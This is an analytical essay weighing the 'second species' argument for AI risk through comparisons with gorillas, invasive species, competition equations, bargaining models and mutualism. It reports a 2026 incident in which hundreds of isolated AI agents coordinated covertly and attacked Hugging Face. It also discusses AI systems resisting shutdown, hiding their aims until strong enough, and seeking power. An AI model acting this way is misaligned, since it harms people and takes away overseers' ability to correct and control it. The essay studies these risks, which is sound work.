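The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for counting AI organisms. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents worked together, but calling them a single actor would be misleading, since about 500 did not take part. An ant colony is a closer comparison. Ants coordinate partly by following each other's scent trails, much as the agents could use what others had left on the board, and some workers stay idle while others forage. But an ant colony raises queens that found new colonies, and its workers cooperate largely because they are close relatives. The agents founded nothing and left no known lineage, so they were not a population in Rainey's sense either.

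They are best described as a temporary group that behaved like a colony for a few days. Such groups may form more easily among AI agents than among animals. Agents built on the same or similar models and given similar tests will often look for the same information at the same time, so they need little persuasion to cooperate. Anyone who judges the danger by what one agent can do alone will therefore underestimate what the agents could do together.

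The argument about power does not require AI systems to act as a united group. Farmers cleared forest and hunters shot animals without agreeing on a policy, and gorilla populations still shrank. The premise about a species is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form, in which many AI systems act in the world and their combined effects determine what happens to people.

### Whether language models are beings

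Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in New York that humanity was creating a new kind of being that would soon surpass it in intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models are not beings, according to Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот*, a Ukrainian news report based on an article in Fortune. He argued that the models only imitate the language of real beings by predicting the next word, and that consciousness consists of inner states rather than behaviour.

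Marcus's objection matters to whether people owe AI systems anything, and it is a good reason not to take a model's statements about wanting to live at face value. But the argument about power does not depend on consciousness. A company can bankrupt its rivals and a virus can kill its host without having experiences. If a language model imitates a skilled hacker closely enough to break into a computer, the owner has the same problem whether or not the model is a being.

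### Intelligence and control

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose group of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and reasoning. He argues that human brains are far from the limit of what is possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles per second, roughly ten million times as many. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, about a million times slower than light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. But an ordinary laptop also has a chip much faster than a neuron, so these comparisons show that there is room above the human level but not that anyone will reach it.

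Some critics deny that "more intelligent than humans" means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and therefore no single scale. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would not be more intelligent than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees' better memory has not given them any power over their future. Likewise, an AI system would not need to be better than people at everything to gain power over them.

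Others doubt that AI will ever surpass human thought. The economist Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times, argued that Copernicus relied on intuition to go beyond the evidence of his time, which an AI system confined to its data could not do. According to Glavcom, Hinton said in his speech that an AI system had that morning proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems with a method nobody had thought of using for it. Such a proof is hard to reconcile with the limit Campanella describes, though it does not make the system more intelligent than people in general.

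Even if AI systems become more intelligent than humans, they will not necessarily take control. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single person without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists technology, numbers and cunning as three ways humans avoid being overwhelmed by stronger animals, and of these only cunning is an ability of the individual mind.

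The premise is therefore more plausible if it says that intelligence brings control when combined with technology and coordination. Chimpanzees lacked both in their dealings with mice, but AI systems would have them, since they already learn from human science and engineering and many copies can work on the same problem. Carlsmith's example is a good objection to the short version of the argument, but it gives much less reason to think that people would be safe from AI than that mice are safe from chimpanzees.

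Ngo adds that humans succeeded because of their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence. A very capable system with no lasting goals might leave people in charge. He worries that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on comparing AI with people, though he finds it unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

Many less intelligent organisms also persist despite what people do to them. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so they quickly evolve resistance to antibiotics. People can cure many infections but cannot rid the world of bacteria. Rats breed fast and eat almost anything, including what people throw away. Conservationists have removed them from the island of South Georgia, but no large city where rats are established has eliminated them. Ants survive mainly because there are so many of them, and most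 live where they don't bother anyone. One 2022 estimate put their number at about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for each person.

These organisms can persist, and bacteria and rats can also do great harm, but none of them can direct what people do. Bacteria can kill a patient, for example, but cannot stop a city from building a hospital. The survival of these organisms is a counterexample to the claim that a more intelligent species can always get rid of a less intelligent one. Russell's question, however, is about autonomy, which people would have lost if they survived in a world run by AI as rats survive in a world run by people.

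Gorillas are much more vulnerable than rats. A female usually gives birth only once every four to six years, and gorillas need large areas of forest. Humans also reproduce slowly, but like rats they eat many foods and live in almost every climate. This adaptability makes humans harder to eliminate by accident than gorillas, though it would protect them less against a deliberate attempt.

### What humans did to gorillas

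Humans have done gorillas enormous harm with very little hostility towards them. In the late 1960s, for example, Rwanda turned about 40 per cent of its gorilla park into farmland for pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide. The government wanted export income, and the gorillas happened to live on the land. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virungas, a range that Rwanda shares with Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, fell from roughly 450 in 1960 to about 250 in 1981.

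Habitat loss was only one cause of the wider decline. Hunters shoot gorillas for meat, and Ebola outbreaks have killed thousands. Hunting is deliberate, but hunters want food or money and, like farmers, need not hate gorillas.

Conservation then reversed the decline in the Virungas. Rangers removed snares, vets treated injured animals, and tourists paid to see them. Rwanda now charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family. By 2016 the Virunga population had reached 604, which is an average growth of about 2.5 per cent per year since 1981. Most other gorillas have done worse:

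| Subspecies | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorilla | 620 (1989) | 1,063 (2018) |
| Grauer's gorilla | about 17,000 (mid-1990s) | about 6,800 (2021) |
| Cross River gorilla | – | about 300 |
| Western lowland gorilla | – | about 360,000 (2013) |

The conservation scientist Samantha Strindberg and colleagues, who made the 2018 estimate for western lowland gorillas, found that the gorilla population was falling by 2.7 per cent a year, a rate that halves it about every 25 years. By the latest figures, there are more than 20,000 people for every gorilla, and only about one gorilla in 350 belongs to the subspecies that is recovering.

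This history supports part of the premise about care, since a more powerful species can ruin a weaker one as a side effect of pursuing something else. But humans later began protecting gorillas, partly because many came to value them for their own sake, so greater power does not rule out concern for the weaker species.

Asking whether humans as a whole care about gorillas is also misleading. Most people probably wish gorillas well, but that does not stop a hunter from shooting one, and a few hundred rangers can do more for gorillas than millions of distant admirers. If there are many AI systems with different aims, their average attitude to people may likewise matter less than what the most harmful and most protective ones do.

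Even successful conservation has not solved Russell's problem for gorillas. Mountain gorillas live in a few parks whose borders people drew, and they will keep those parks only as long as people allow it. Humans who depended on more intelligent machines in a similar way might be safe and well fed but would no longer decide their own future.

People may also find it hard to tell whether a more powerful creature cares about them. Carlsmith compares two documentaries about meetings between species. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the film-maker Craig Foster visits a wild octopus for most of her short life and gains her trust. He is the stronger party, and he is gentle with her. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among Alaskan bears he loves, until one of them kills and eats him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like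 people in bear costumes.

Carlsmith argues that developers train AI systems to seem human, and that the systems may have reasons to seem more human than they are. A friendly manner is therefore weaker evidence that an AI system cares about people than it would be in an animal that nobody trained to be friendly.

### What gorillas could not do

The most important disanalogy is that people design AI systems, whereas gorillas did not design humans. AI developers can shape, inspect and retrain their systems, which also learn from what people have written about how to treat one another. Gorillas had no influence over human evolution, could not examine early humans' brains or correct their behaviour, and played no part in bringing up human children.

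Carlsmith considers control over how the new agents are created a more important objection than his example of the mice. This control could be what Bartha calls a critical disanalogy. Greater intelligence gave humans control over gorillas regardless of what gorillas wanted, but designers might be able to build a more intelligent system that wants people to stay in control.

These advantages help only if people use them well. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had trained the agents itself and could examine their records. Yet according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, which gorillas could never have done to humans, but it had not been watching closely enough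 to stop the attack.

Bostrom's sparrows have an advantage over gorillas, since they can raise the owl from an egg. They are in danger because they plan to fetch the egg first and think about taming later. The few sparrows who stay behind to work out how to tame an owl have none to practise on, whereas AI developers can already practise on weaker systems. But success with these systems may not carry over to much more capable ones, just as an owl chick that behaves well may still be dangerous when it grows up.

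People sometimes reply that they could always switch a dangerous system off. Russell compares this to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. Like his coffee-fetching robot, a system much more intelligent than its operators would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, and it would have prepared for them to try. He proposes that designers, while they still have the advantage, build systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour.

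A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why uncertainty could help. Suppose a system thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40 per cent chance of costing them 20. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person who knows which is true decide:

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
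- Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will stop a harmful plan.

The system therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the system becomes certain that its plan is good, because the person then has nothing to add. It is weaker if the system thinks the person often makes mistakes. It also depends on developers being able to give a system this kind of objective, which gorillas had no chance to do with humans.

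Carlsmith does not rest his own estimate of the risk on the comparison with chimpanzees. In his 2021 report, he replaced it with six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% |
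| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

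Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, though in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The designers' advantages matter most to the third premise, to which he gave 40 per cent. If he had thought those advantages nearly useless and given it 80 per cent, the product would have doubled to about 10 per cent. We cannot use the comparison with gorillas to judge whether 40 or 80 per cent is closer to the truth, because gorillas never had those advantages.

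Ngo separates the question of whether the second species argument is correct from how seriously to take it. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. People might doubt the message, or doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still have good reason to prepare. But Ngo warns against concluding from this that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1 per cent. If the chance were that low, he thinks, the argument would probably contain basic confusions that people would need to clear up before they could start work on making AI safer.

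## Competition, invasive species and bargaining power

Humans took land from gorillas but compete with them for little else. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI may be a much closer competitor, more like an invasive species. They ask whether people and AI systems could settle into an arrangement that benefits both, as many pairs of species have. Even a predator, they write, cannot hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey to survive. But predators and prey occupy different niches, whereas developers design AI systems to do what people have traditionally done. A native species that faces an invader with large advantages tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives at all.

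Bengio and colleagues make this argument in words. Ecologists have equations for both relationships, and these show what each comparison assumes.

### When a predator needs its prey

Individual predators show no restraint, and a fox will eat the last rabbit in a valley if it can catch it. Prey usually survive because predators starve when prey become scarce. In the model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s, the number of predators P changes at the rate

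dP/dt = (bN − m)P,

where N is the number of prey, b is how much each prey animal adds to the predators' growth rate, and m is the rate at which predators die. Predators increase only while N is greater than m/b. If b is 0.01 and m is 0.5, they need more than 50 prey.

This protection weakens if the predators have other food. If that food adds s to their growth rate, they need only (m − s)/b prey, which is 10 if s is 0.4. If s is 0.5 or more, they can live without this prey, and hunger no longer reduces their numbers before they eat the last of it.

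Ecologists call it *hyper-predation* when an abundant prey supports many predators, which then devastate a scarcer prey. *Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island* describes evidence that introduced rabbits, rats and mice cause hyper-predation by feeding feral cats. So the claim that predators cannot exterminate their prey holds only for predators with no good alternative food. Lo and Zhao's model has the same condition, since its AI systems cannot drive the human population to zero as long as the systems depend entirely on people to restore them after failures.

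### The competition equations

Two species can harm each other without either eating the other, because each uses resources that the other needs. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, use the standard equations for this, which also carry the names of Lotka and Volterra:

dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ (1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂)/K₁)

dx₂/dt = r₂x₂ (1 − (x₂ + a₂₁x₁)/K₂)

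Let x₁ be the number of natives and x₂ the number of newcomers. K₁ and K₂ are their *carrying capacities*, the numbers the place could support without the other species, and r₁ and r₂ set how fast they grow. a₁₂ represents the overlap between their niches, measured by how much of the natives' capacity each newcomer takes up. It is 0 if the two species use entirely different resources and 1 if a newcomer takes up as much as another native would. Likewise, a₂₁ is the effect of each native on the newcomers.

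Newcomers on their own level off at K₂. A few natives among them can increase only if the newcomers leave some of the natives' capacity unused, which requires

a₁₂K₂ < K₁.

By the same reasoning, a few newcomers can increase among established natives only if a₂₁K₁ < K₂. If this holds and a₁₂K₂ > K₁, the natives die out.

Suppose the natives' capacity is 100, the newcomers' is 300, and each individual takes up half a unit of the other species' capacity. The 300 newcomers take up 150 units of a capacity of only 100, so the natives disappear. If each newcomer takes up only 0.2 units, together they take up 60, and both species persist. The number of natives then settles at

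(100 − 0.2 × 300) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 44.

The table gives the outcome for other invented values, with the natives' capacity still 100 and a₂₁ still 0.5.

| Newcomers' capacity (K₂) | Overlap (a₁₂) | Natives in the end | Newcomers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 | 0 | 300 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 44 | 278 |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 101 |

Overlap in resource use therefore matters as much as strength. The natives are safe from any number of newcomers if the two groups use entirely different resources, but if they use exactly the same ones, a 1 per cent advantage is enough for the newcomers to eliminate them.

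The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause saw both extinction and coexistence in the 1930s, when he grew species of single-celled *Paramecium* together in tubes. Of two species that ate the same suspended bacteria, one always died out. A third species, which fed mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube, coexisted with either.

The condition for exclusion does not include growth rates. A newcomer that multiplies a hundred times faster will displace the natives sooner, but only if it would have displaced them anyway. Applied to AI, this means the speed of copying affects the outcome less than the number of copies the available resources can support and how much those copies use of what people need. The exception is when each species, at its full population, would exclude the other. The species that starts with a large lead then usually wins, which would favour people while AI systems are still few.

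Overlap also makes it harder for a newcomer to get started. Badali and Zilman calculated that a lone arrival's chance of establishing itself among equally strong natives falls roughly linearly as overlap increases. An occupied niche therefore offers some protection against a lone newcomer of equal strength, but little against AI systems, which companies introduce in large numbers and keep improving.

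Competition does not require hostility. The original Lotka-Volterra equations leave out violent clashes, which *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) adds as a separate effect. The paper also mentions that researchers use the original equations to model one technology replacing another, so the competitors need not be organisms. Hintze writes that whether AI could be a competitor depends on whether it is alive, but horses lost out to machines that were not. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, largely because tractors and motor vehicles did their work more cheaply. The more important question is whether AI and humans share a niche, which Hintze leaves open.

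### What people and AI would compete for

Badali and Zilman note that ecologists still disagree about what a niche is. In the 1920s, Charles Elton described it as an animal's role in its community, such as eating carrion. G. Evelyn Hutchinson later defined it by the conditions and resources a species needs. Bengio and colleagues show that AI is entering the human niche in Elton's sense, because it does the same jobs as people. But exclusion depends on competition for resources, and a machine can do human work without using the resources people need, as a pocket calculator does when it replaces arithmetic by hand.

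In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) look for AI's own needs in the building that houses it. They compare a data centre to an organism, with walls for a skin and a cooling system that keeps it between 18 and 27°C. It competes with plants for land and sunlight, and with animals and people for water and energy. It can't reproduce without people, who willingly build more data centres because they want the computation.

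Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, a little under 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and much of that went to ordinary websites and storage rather than AI. If their consumption doubled every four years, they would need as much electricity in about 24 years as the whole world generates now. Competition for electricity is already stronger in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024.

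Data centres take up little land, but generating their power could take more. A solar farm produces very roughly 7 watts per square metre on average, so 55 gigawatts would need about 8,000 square kilometres, or around one part in 6,000 of the world's farmland. Land would become a serious source of conflict only after an enormous expansion of data centres.

People and AI already compete for chips. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers of memory chips, announced that it would close its consumer brand Crucial to supply faster-growing customers, mainly data centres. More expensive laptops are a nuisance, but people don't need memory chips to survive.

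Paid work provides about half of the world's income, and most people use their earnings to buy food and housing. If AI systems do the same work as people, this overlap in roles could therefore become an overlap in resources.

In ecology, David Tilman's *R\* rule* predicts that when several species depend on one scarce resource, the species able to survive on the lowest level of it will displace the others. Suppose a person needs $3 an hour to live, and an AI system can do an hour of the same work for $2 of electricity and hardware. Employers will pay no more than $2, so the person cannot live on the wage. Tilman's rule also allows two species to coexist if each does better on a different resource. People could likewise keep earning a living in jobs where customers prefer a human being, if there were enough of those jobs.

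But people can get food without earning wages. Horses had no property or vote, whereas people can own shares in AI companies, vote to tax those companies, draw pensions and receive public benefits. The equivalent of a₁₂ for people therefore depends partly on law. Whether a given amount of automation ruins or enriches a country could depend on whether its people live entirely on wages or own the machines.

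Carrying capacity is even harder to apply to AI. The equations treat it as a constant, but people can build more power stations and chip factories, and farming and fertiliser have greatly increased the number of people the Earth can support since the Stone Age. AI might raise that number further by improving crops or energy. A newcomer that helps the natives would have a negative a₁₂. The unit to count is also unclear, since a company can start and stop copies within seconds. Electricity use may be a better unit than the number of systems, but two systems using the same power can do very different things.

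The equations therefore cannot forecast what will happen to people. They are mainly useful for showing that AI systems would not exclude people just by being able to do human jobs. The systems would also have to take resources that people cannot replace.

Whether AI systems compete with humans or on behalf of them depends on what the systems pursue. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) treats AI agents that act for their own survival as a second species competing with humans for finite resources. If agents instead serve their users, it argues, conflicts between agents reflect conflicts between users, as when several people use AI to apply for the same job. Companies' current competition for electricity and chips is closer to this second case. It can still leave some people much worse off, even though no AI system is pursuing goals of its own.

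### What invasion biology has found

Invasive species are a small fraction of the species people have moved around the world. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) defines an *alien* species as one that humans have brought to a new region, deliberately or by accident. It is *established* if it maintains a population there, and *invasive* if it then spreads widely. Between 1500 and 2000, people introduced at least 971 bird species outside their native ranges, and only 37 per cent became established. Of the roughly 14,000 plant species that have become established somewhere new, only about 2,500 are invasive.

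Invasive species contributed to 261 of 782 recorded animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, more than any other cause. In *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, four of the twelve groups studied (rats, cats, pigs, and the weasel family grouped with mongooses) accounted for most of the variation in losses of threatened vertebrates on islands.

| Invader | Place | Effect on natives | Losses |
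|---|---|---|---|
| Rosy wolfsnail | Pacific islands | Eats them | At least 134 species of snail |
| Nile perch | Lake Victoria | Eats them | 200 species of cichlid fish |
| Amphibian chytrid fungus | Worldwide | Infects them | 90 species, some presumed extinct |
| Zebra and quagga mussels | North America | Grow on them and take their food | Several dozen species of mussel, locally |

Pyšek and colleagues report that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to drive native species extinct. They also know of no plant extinction caused by invading plants alone. Competitors more often reduce natives to small remnant populations. This reverses the comparison made by Bengio and colleagues, who move from predators to competitors in their analogy because they think predators have a reason to leave prey alive.

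Slow competition can end in extinction. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* uses a model in which native species coexist because some are good at keeping the space they occupy and others at colonizing empty space. An invader can disrupt this coexistence if it has escaped its natural enemies and people keep introducing more of it. It may then eventually eliminate similar natives from an area, after a gradual change in how common each species is. So one reason for the lack of recorded plant extinctions may be that too little time has passed.

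Invasive species do the most harm on islands, where species found nowhere else often evolved without mammals that hunt or graze and have nowhere to escape to. *Scientists' warning*, a review of threats to island life, points out that invaders may also arrive without the parasites and predators that limited their numbers at home. Predation is only part of the harm they do. In *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity*, only 9 of 679 strong harms that large plant-eating mammals did on islands involved eating native animals.

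Removing an invader is easiest before it spreads. In 2000 divers found the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* in a lagoon near San Diego, and California eradicated it within six years for about $7 million. The same seaweed covered about a square metre when it appeared off Monaco in 1984. Nobody removed it, and it spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean seabed. Removal sometimes works even after an invader has spread. People have eradicated invasive mammals 251 times on 181 islands, which helped 236 native species.

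### Which findings apply to AI

The high failure rate of introduced species is little reason to be reassured about AI. Many introduced species fail because the climate is wrong or because too few individuals arrive. AI systems are more like an invasive species that people keep reintroducing, because developers build them for the human economy, replace those that fail and release the successful ones in millions of copies.

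The finding that a few alien species do most of the damage is more likely to apply to AI, where the most harmful systems may also matter more than the average one. Biologists have trouble identifying these species in advance. Some, like new AI systems, have no history from which to predict their effects. About a quarter of the alien species first recorded between 2000 and 2005 had never been recorded as aliens anywhere before.

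The comparison between humanity and vulnerable island species holds only in part. Like a flightless bird on a remote island, humanity has no experience of a more intelligent opponent and nowhere else to go. But people can change their behaviour within days of a warning, while a bird's defences take many generations to evolve. Invasive species also arrive with abilities that evolved elsewhere, whereas AI systems are made by developers who can examine them before release.

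The case for early action is the most useful lesson because it depends on growth and spread, not on traits peculiar to animals. A program on ten computers is easier to remove than one on ten million. Many countries now ban the import of listed species, and some prohibit every planned introduction unless the species is shown to be low-risk. The proposed ban on self-replicating AI agents is a similar precaution, and it would be useful even if such agents never evolve as Müller and colleagues fear.

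Economic value makes it hard to control either invasive species or AI systems early. Colonial officials put Nile perch into Lake Victoria to improve the fishing. Some of New Zealand's invasive plants are also valuable crops, so the people who profit from them resist control. AI systems will often be most profitable when they are spreading fastest, and harm may become obvious only after many businesses depend on them.

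### Why a balance of power supports agreements

Unlike native and invasive species, people and AI systems might be able to negotiate. Bengio and colleagues think a deal is possible while an AI system is useful and too weak to take over. They expect the deal to last only until the system is strong enough to do so, because agreements usually depend on neither side being sure of winning. For example, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because an attack would probably destroy the attacker as well.

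A simple model, which the political scientist James Fearon made well known in 1995, shows why this matters. Suppose people and an AI system are dividing something worth 1 in total, and that whoever wins a fight takes all of it. If the AI system wins with probability p and fighting costs it c, a fight is worth

p − c

to it on average. It will accept any peaceful share at least that large, so people can keep at most 1 − (p − c).

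| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.91 |

People would get these shares only if they could make a final offer. In the first case, if people would also lose 0.2 by fighting, they too would accept as little as 0.3, and the two sides could settle anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. In the third case, the AI system has almost no reason to leave people anything. The last row shows how a side with little hope of victory can still protect itself, as a small nuclear power can by making war ruinous for a large one.

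An expected change in power can prevent agreement even when the sides are equal now. Suppose people could try to shut an AI system down today, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and would lose 0.2 in the attempt. They expect the third row of the table to apply in the next two periods, and each of the three periods is worth 1. Trying to shut the system down is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3 to them. The best possible deal gives them everything today and 0.02 in each later period, for a total of 1.04. They therefore do better to act now, even if the AI system promises to be generous later, because nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

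Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system which expects its developers to replace it may act early, even if it is unsure of success, because its position will only get worse. They also expect a system to hide its aims while it is too weak to win. People might then believe they had an agreement with a system that was only waiting until it was stronger.

### Law, rival systems and repeated dealings

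The first objection is that the law often lets weak people live safely among strong ones. A burglar may be stronger than a householder, but he also has to contend with the police. In the model, law increases the losses from fighting. If it raises an AI system's losses from 0.01 to 0.5, people can keep 0.51 instead of 0.02, although the system would still win 99 per cent of fights.

Legal protection works only while the courts and police are stronger than whoever breaks the law, and willing to act. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Federal troops still drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died. Law would be a poor defence against AI systems if governments had come to rely on those systems to enforce it. It could do much more before then, for example by preventing any one system from controlling both a country's weapons and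 its power supply.

Competition between many AI systems might also protect people, because a system that attacked them would have to consider how its rivals would respond. Siam, for example, kept its independence in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies to a shared border. But rival European powers divided most of Africa among themselves. Rivalry helps the weaker party when the stronger ones gain more by blocking each other than by dividing what they could take from it. AI systems built on the same model may not be rivals, as the agents that cooperated against Hugging Face suggest.

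The last objection is that people and AI systems would deal with each other many times, so betrayal would cost an AI system the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth b per round and continues after each round with probability δ. It is then worth

b / (1 − δ)

in total. With b = 1 and δ = 0.9, that is 10, so a betrayal that gains 5 does not pay. But if the AI system learns to do most of what people did for it and b falls to 0.1, future cooperation is worth only 1, and the same betrayal becomes attractive. Repeated dealings also deter betrayal only if the victim can respond afterwards. A betrayal that permanently disempowers people leaves them no later round in which to punish it, though other AI systems might still refuse to trust the betrayer.

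All these calculations assume that the AI system wants a larger share for itself, which its developers may be able to prevent. Bengio and colleagues also conclude this, and recommend either not building superintelligent agents or first making them safe by design. They propose a *Scientist AI*, trained to explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its owners would still have interests to bargain over, but the system itself would have none if it worked as intended.

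## Mutual dependence and parental care as reasons to protect the weaker side

A weak party can live safely beside a strong one if the strong one needs it or cares about it. Biologists have studied both *mutualism*, in which two species each gain from the other, and parental care, in which a capable animal looks after a helpless one. Butler argued from mutualism when he conjectured that machines would be kind to the humans they depended on. Hinton has recently argued from parental care.

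### Plants, bacteria and cheating

Peas, clover and soybeans need nitrogen compounds, which many soils lack. Bacteria called rhizobia can make these compounds from the nitrogen in air. The plant houses the bacteria in small root swellings called nodules and feeds them carbon compounds from photosynthesis. The bacteria multiply inside the nodule, and some return to the soil when it dies.

Making nitrogen compounds takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce, so a strain that makes fewer of them can multiply faster. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* points out that such cheats are more likely to arise among the bacteria than the plants, because bacteria can divide within hours while plants take months or years to reproduce. Plants also cannot reliably keep cheats out, because some useless strains acquire the genes for the chemical signals that let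 bacteria into a root.

Plants can, however, punish cheating bacteria once the bacteria are inside their roots. In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded soybean nodules with air in which argon replaced the nitrogen, so the bacteria had no nitrogen to fix. The plants cut the nodules' oxygen supply, and the bacteria reproduced about half as much as those in normal air. According to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, peas punish whole nodules rather than single cells. A cheat may therefore escape punishment if it shares a nodule with productive neighbours.

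A mutualism can also break down when one side gets what it needs elsewhere, as when fertiliser gives plants the nitrogen that bacteria called rhizobia would otherwise supply. Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia*, cite their earlier finding that long-term use of nitrogen fertiliser caused rhizobia to evolve into less cooperative partners. However, *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites models in which extra nitrogen hardly affects cooperation as long as plants keep punishing poor strains, and a field study that found that crop management had little effect.

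Some partners that depend on each other become independent under stress. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, researchers stressed bacteria that could survive only by exchanging amino acids. The mutualism broke down as the bacteria adapted, and the paper suggests that independence may be the best strategy when a partnership limits how well both sides can cope with stress.

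### When helping people would help AI systems spread

Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour helping people. In their model, each copy of a system is either *aligned*, and spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, or *self-directed*, and spends everything on making more copies. Helping therefore slows a system's spread. A healthier or richer human population does not make up for this, because rival systems that did not help benefit from it too.

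Shared failures can give a lineage of AI copies a reason to help people. The copies use the same weights, software and data centres, so a single fault might disable all of them at once. If people restore the helpful copies first, helping works as insurance for the lineage.

Suppose a failure happens in one AI generation out of 20 (a generation is one cycle of training and release), helping costs a tenth of a copy's resources, and people restore every aligned copy and no others. A self-directed copy doubles in a normal generation. The last column shows how large each lineage would be after 19 normal generations and one failure, compared with the half-aligned lineage:

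| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Relative size after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 25% | × 1.95 | × 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1 | 0.72 |

The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out, while the wholly aligned lineage gives up more growth than its protection against failure is worth. None of this requires an AI system to want to help or to foresee a failure.

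When people restore systems after failures but give them no other rewards, selection favours an aligned share of

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Here p is the probability of a failure in each generation. The accuracy with which people direct their help is s, meaning that they restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's capacity to restore itself with people's capacity to restore it.

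The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the restoration that self-directed copies receive by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. One of Lo and Zhao's numerical cases has a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping. The formula then gives:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | Self-repair relative to human help | Share of copies that help |
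|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

In this case, selection favours AI systems that help people only if people direct their own help with an accuracy of at least 85.5 per cent, even when the systems cannot repair themselves at all. Once self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity, no accuracy is high enough. An AI lineage could therefore get most of its repairs from people and still have no evolutionary reason to benefit them.

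Both conditions can weaken as AI spreads. A lineage can put resources into its own repair, and once that provides insurance with fewer resources than helping people does, selection abruptly starts to favor it instead. A growing number of AI systems may also have to share a limited supply of human help, so each gets less. On the human side, someone has to check which systems deserve help. If everyone benefits equally from the checking, people who leave it to others do better, and it may stop.

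### Too little help to survive on

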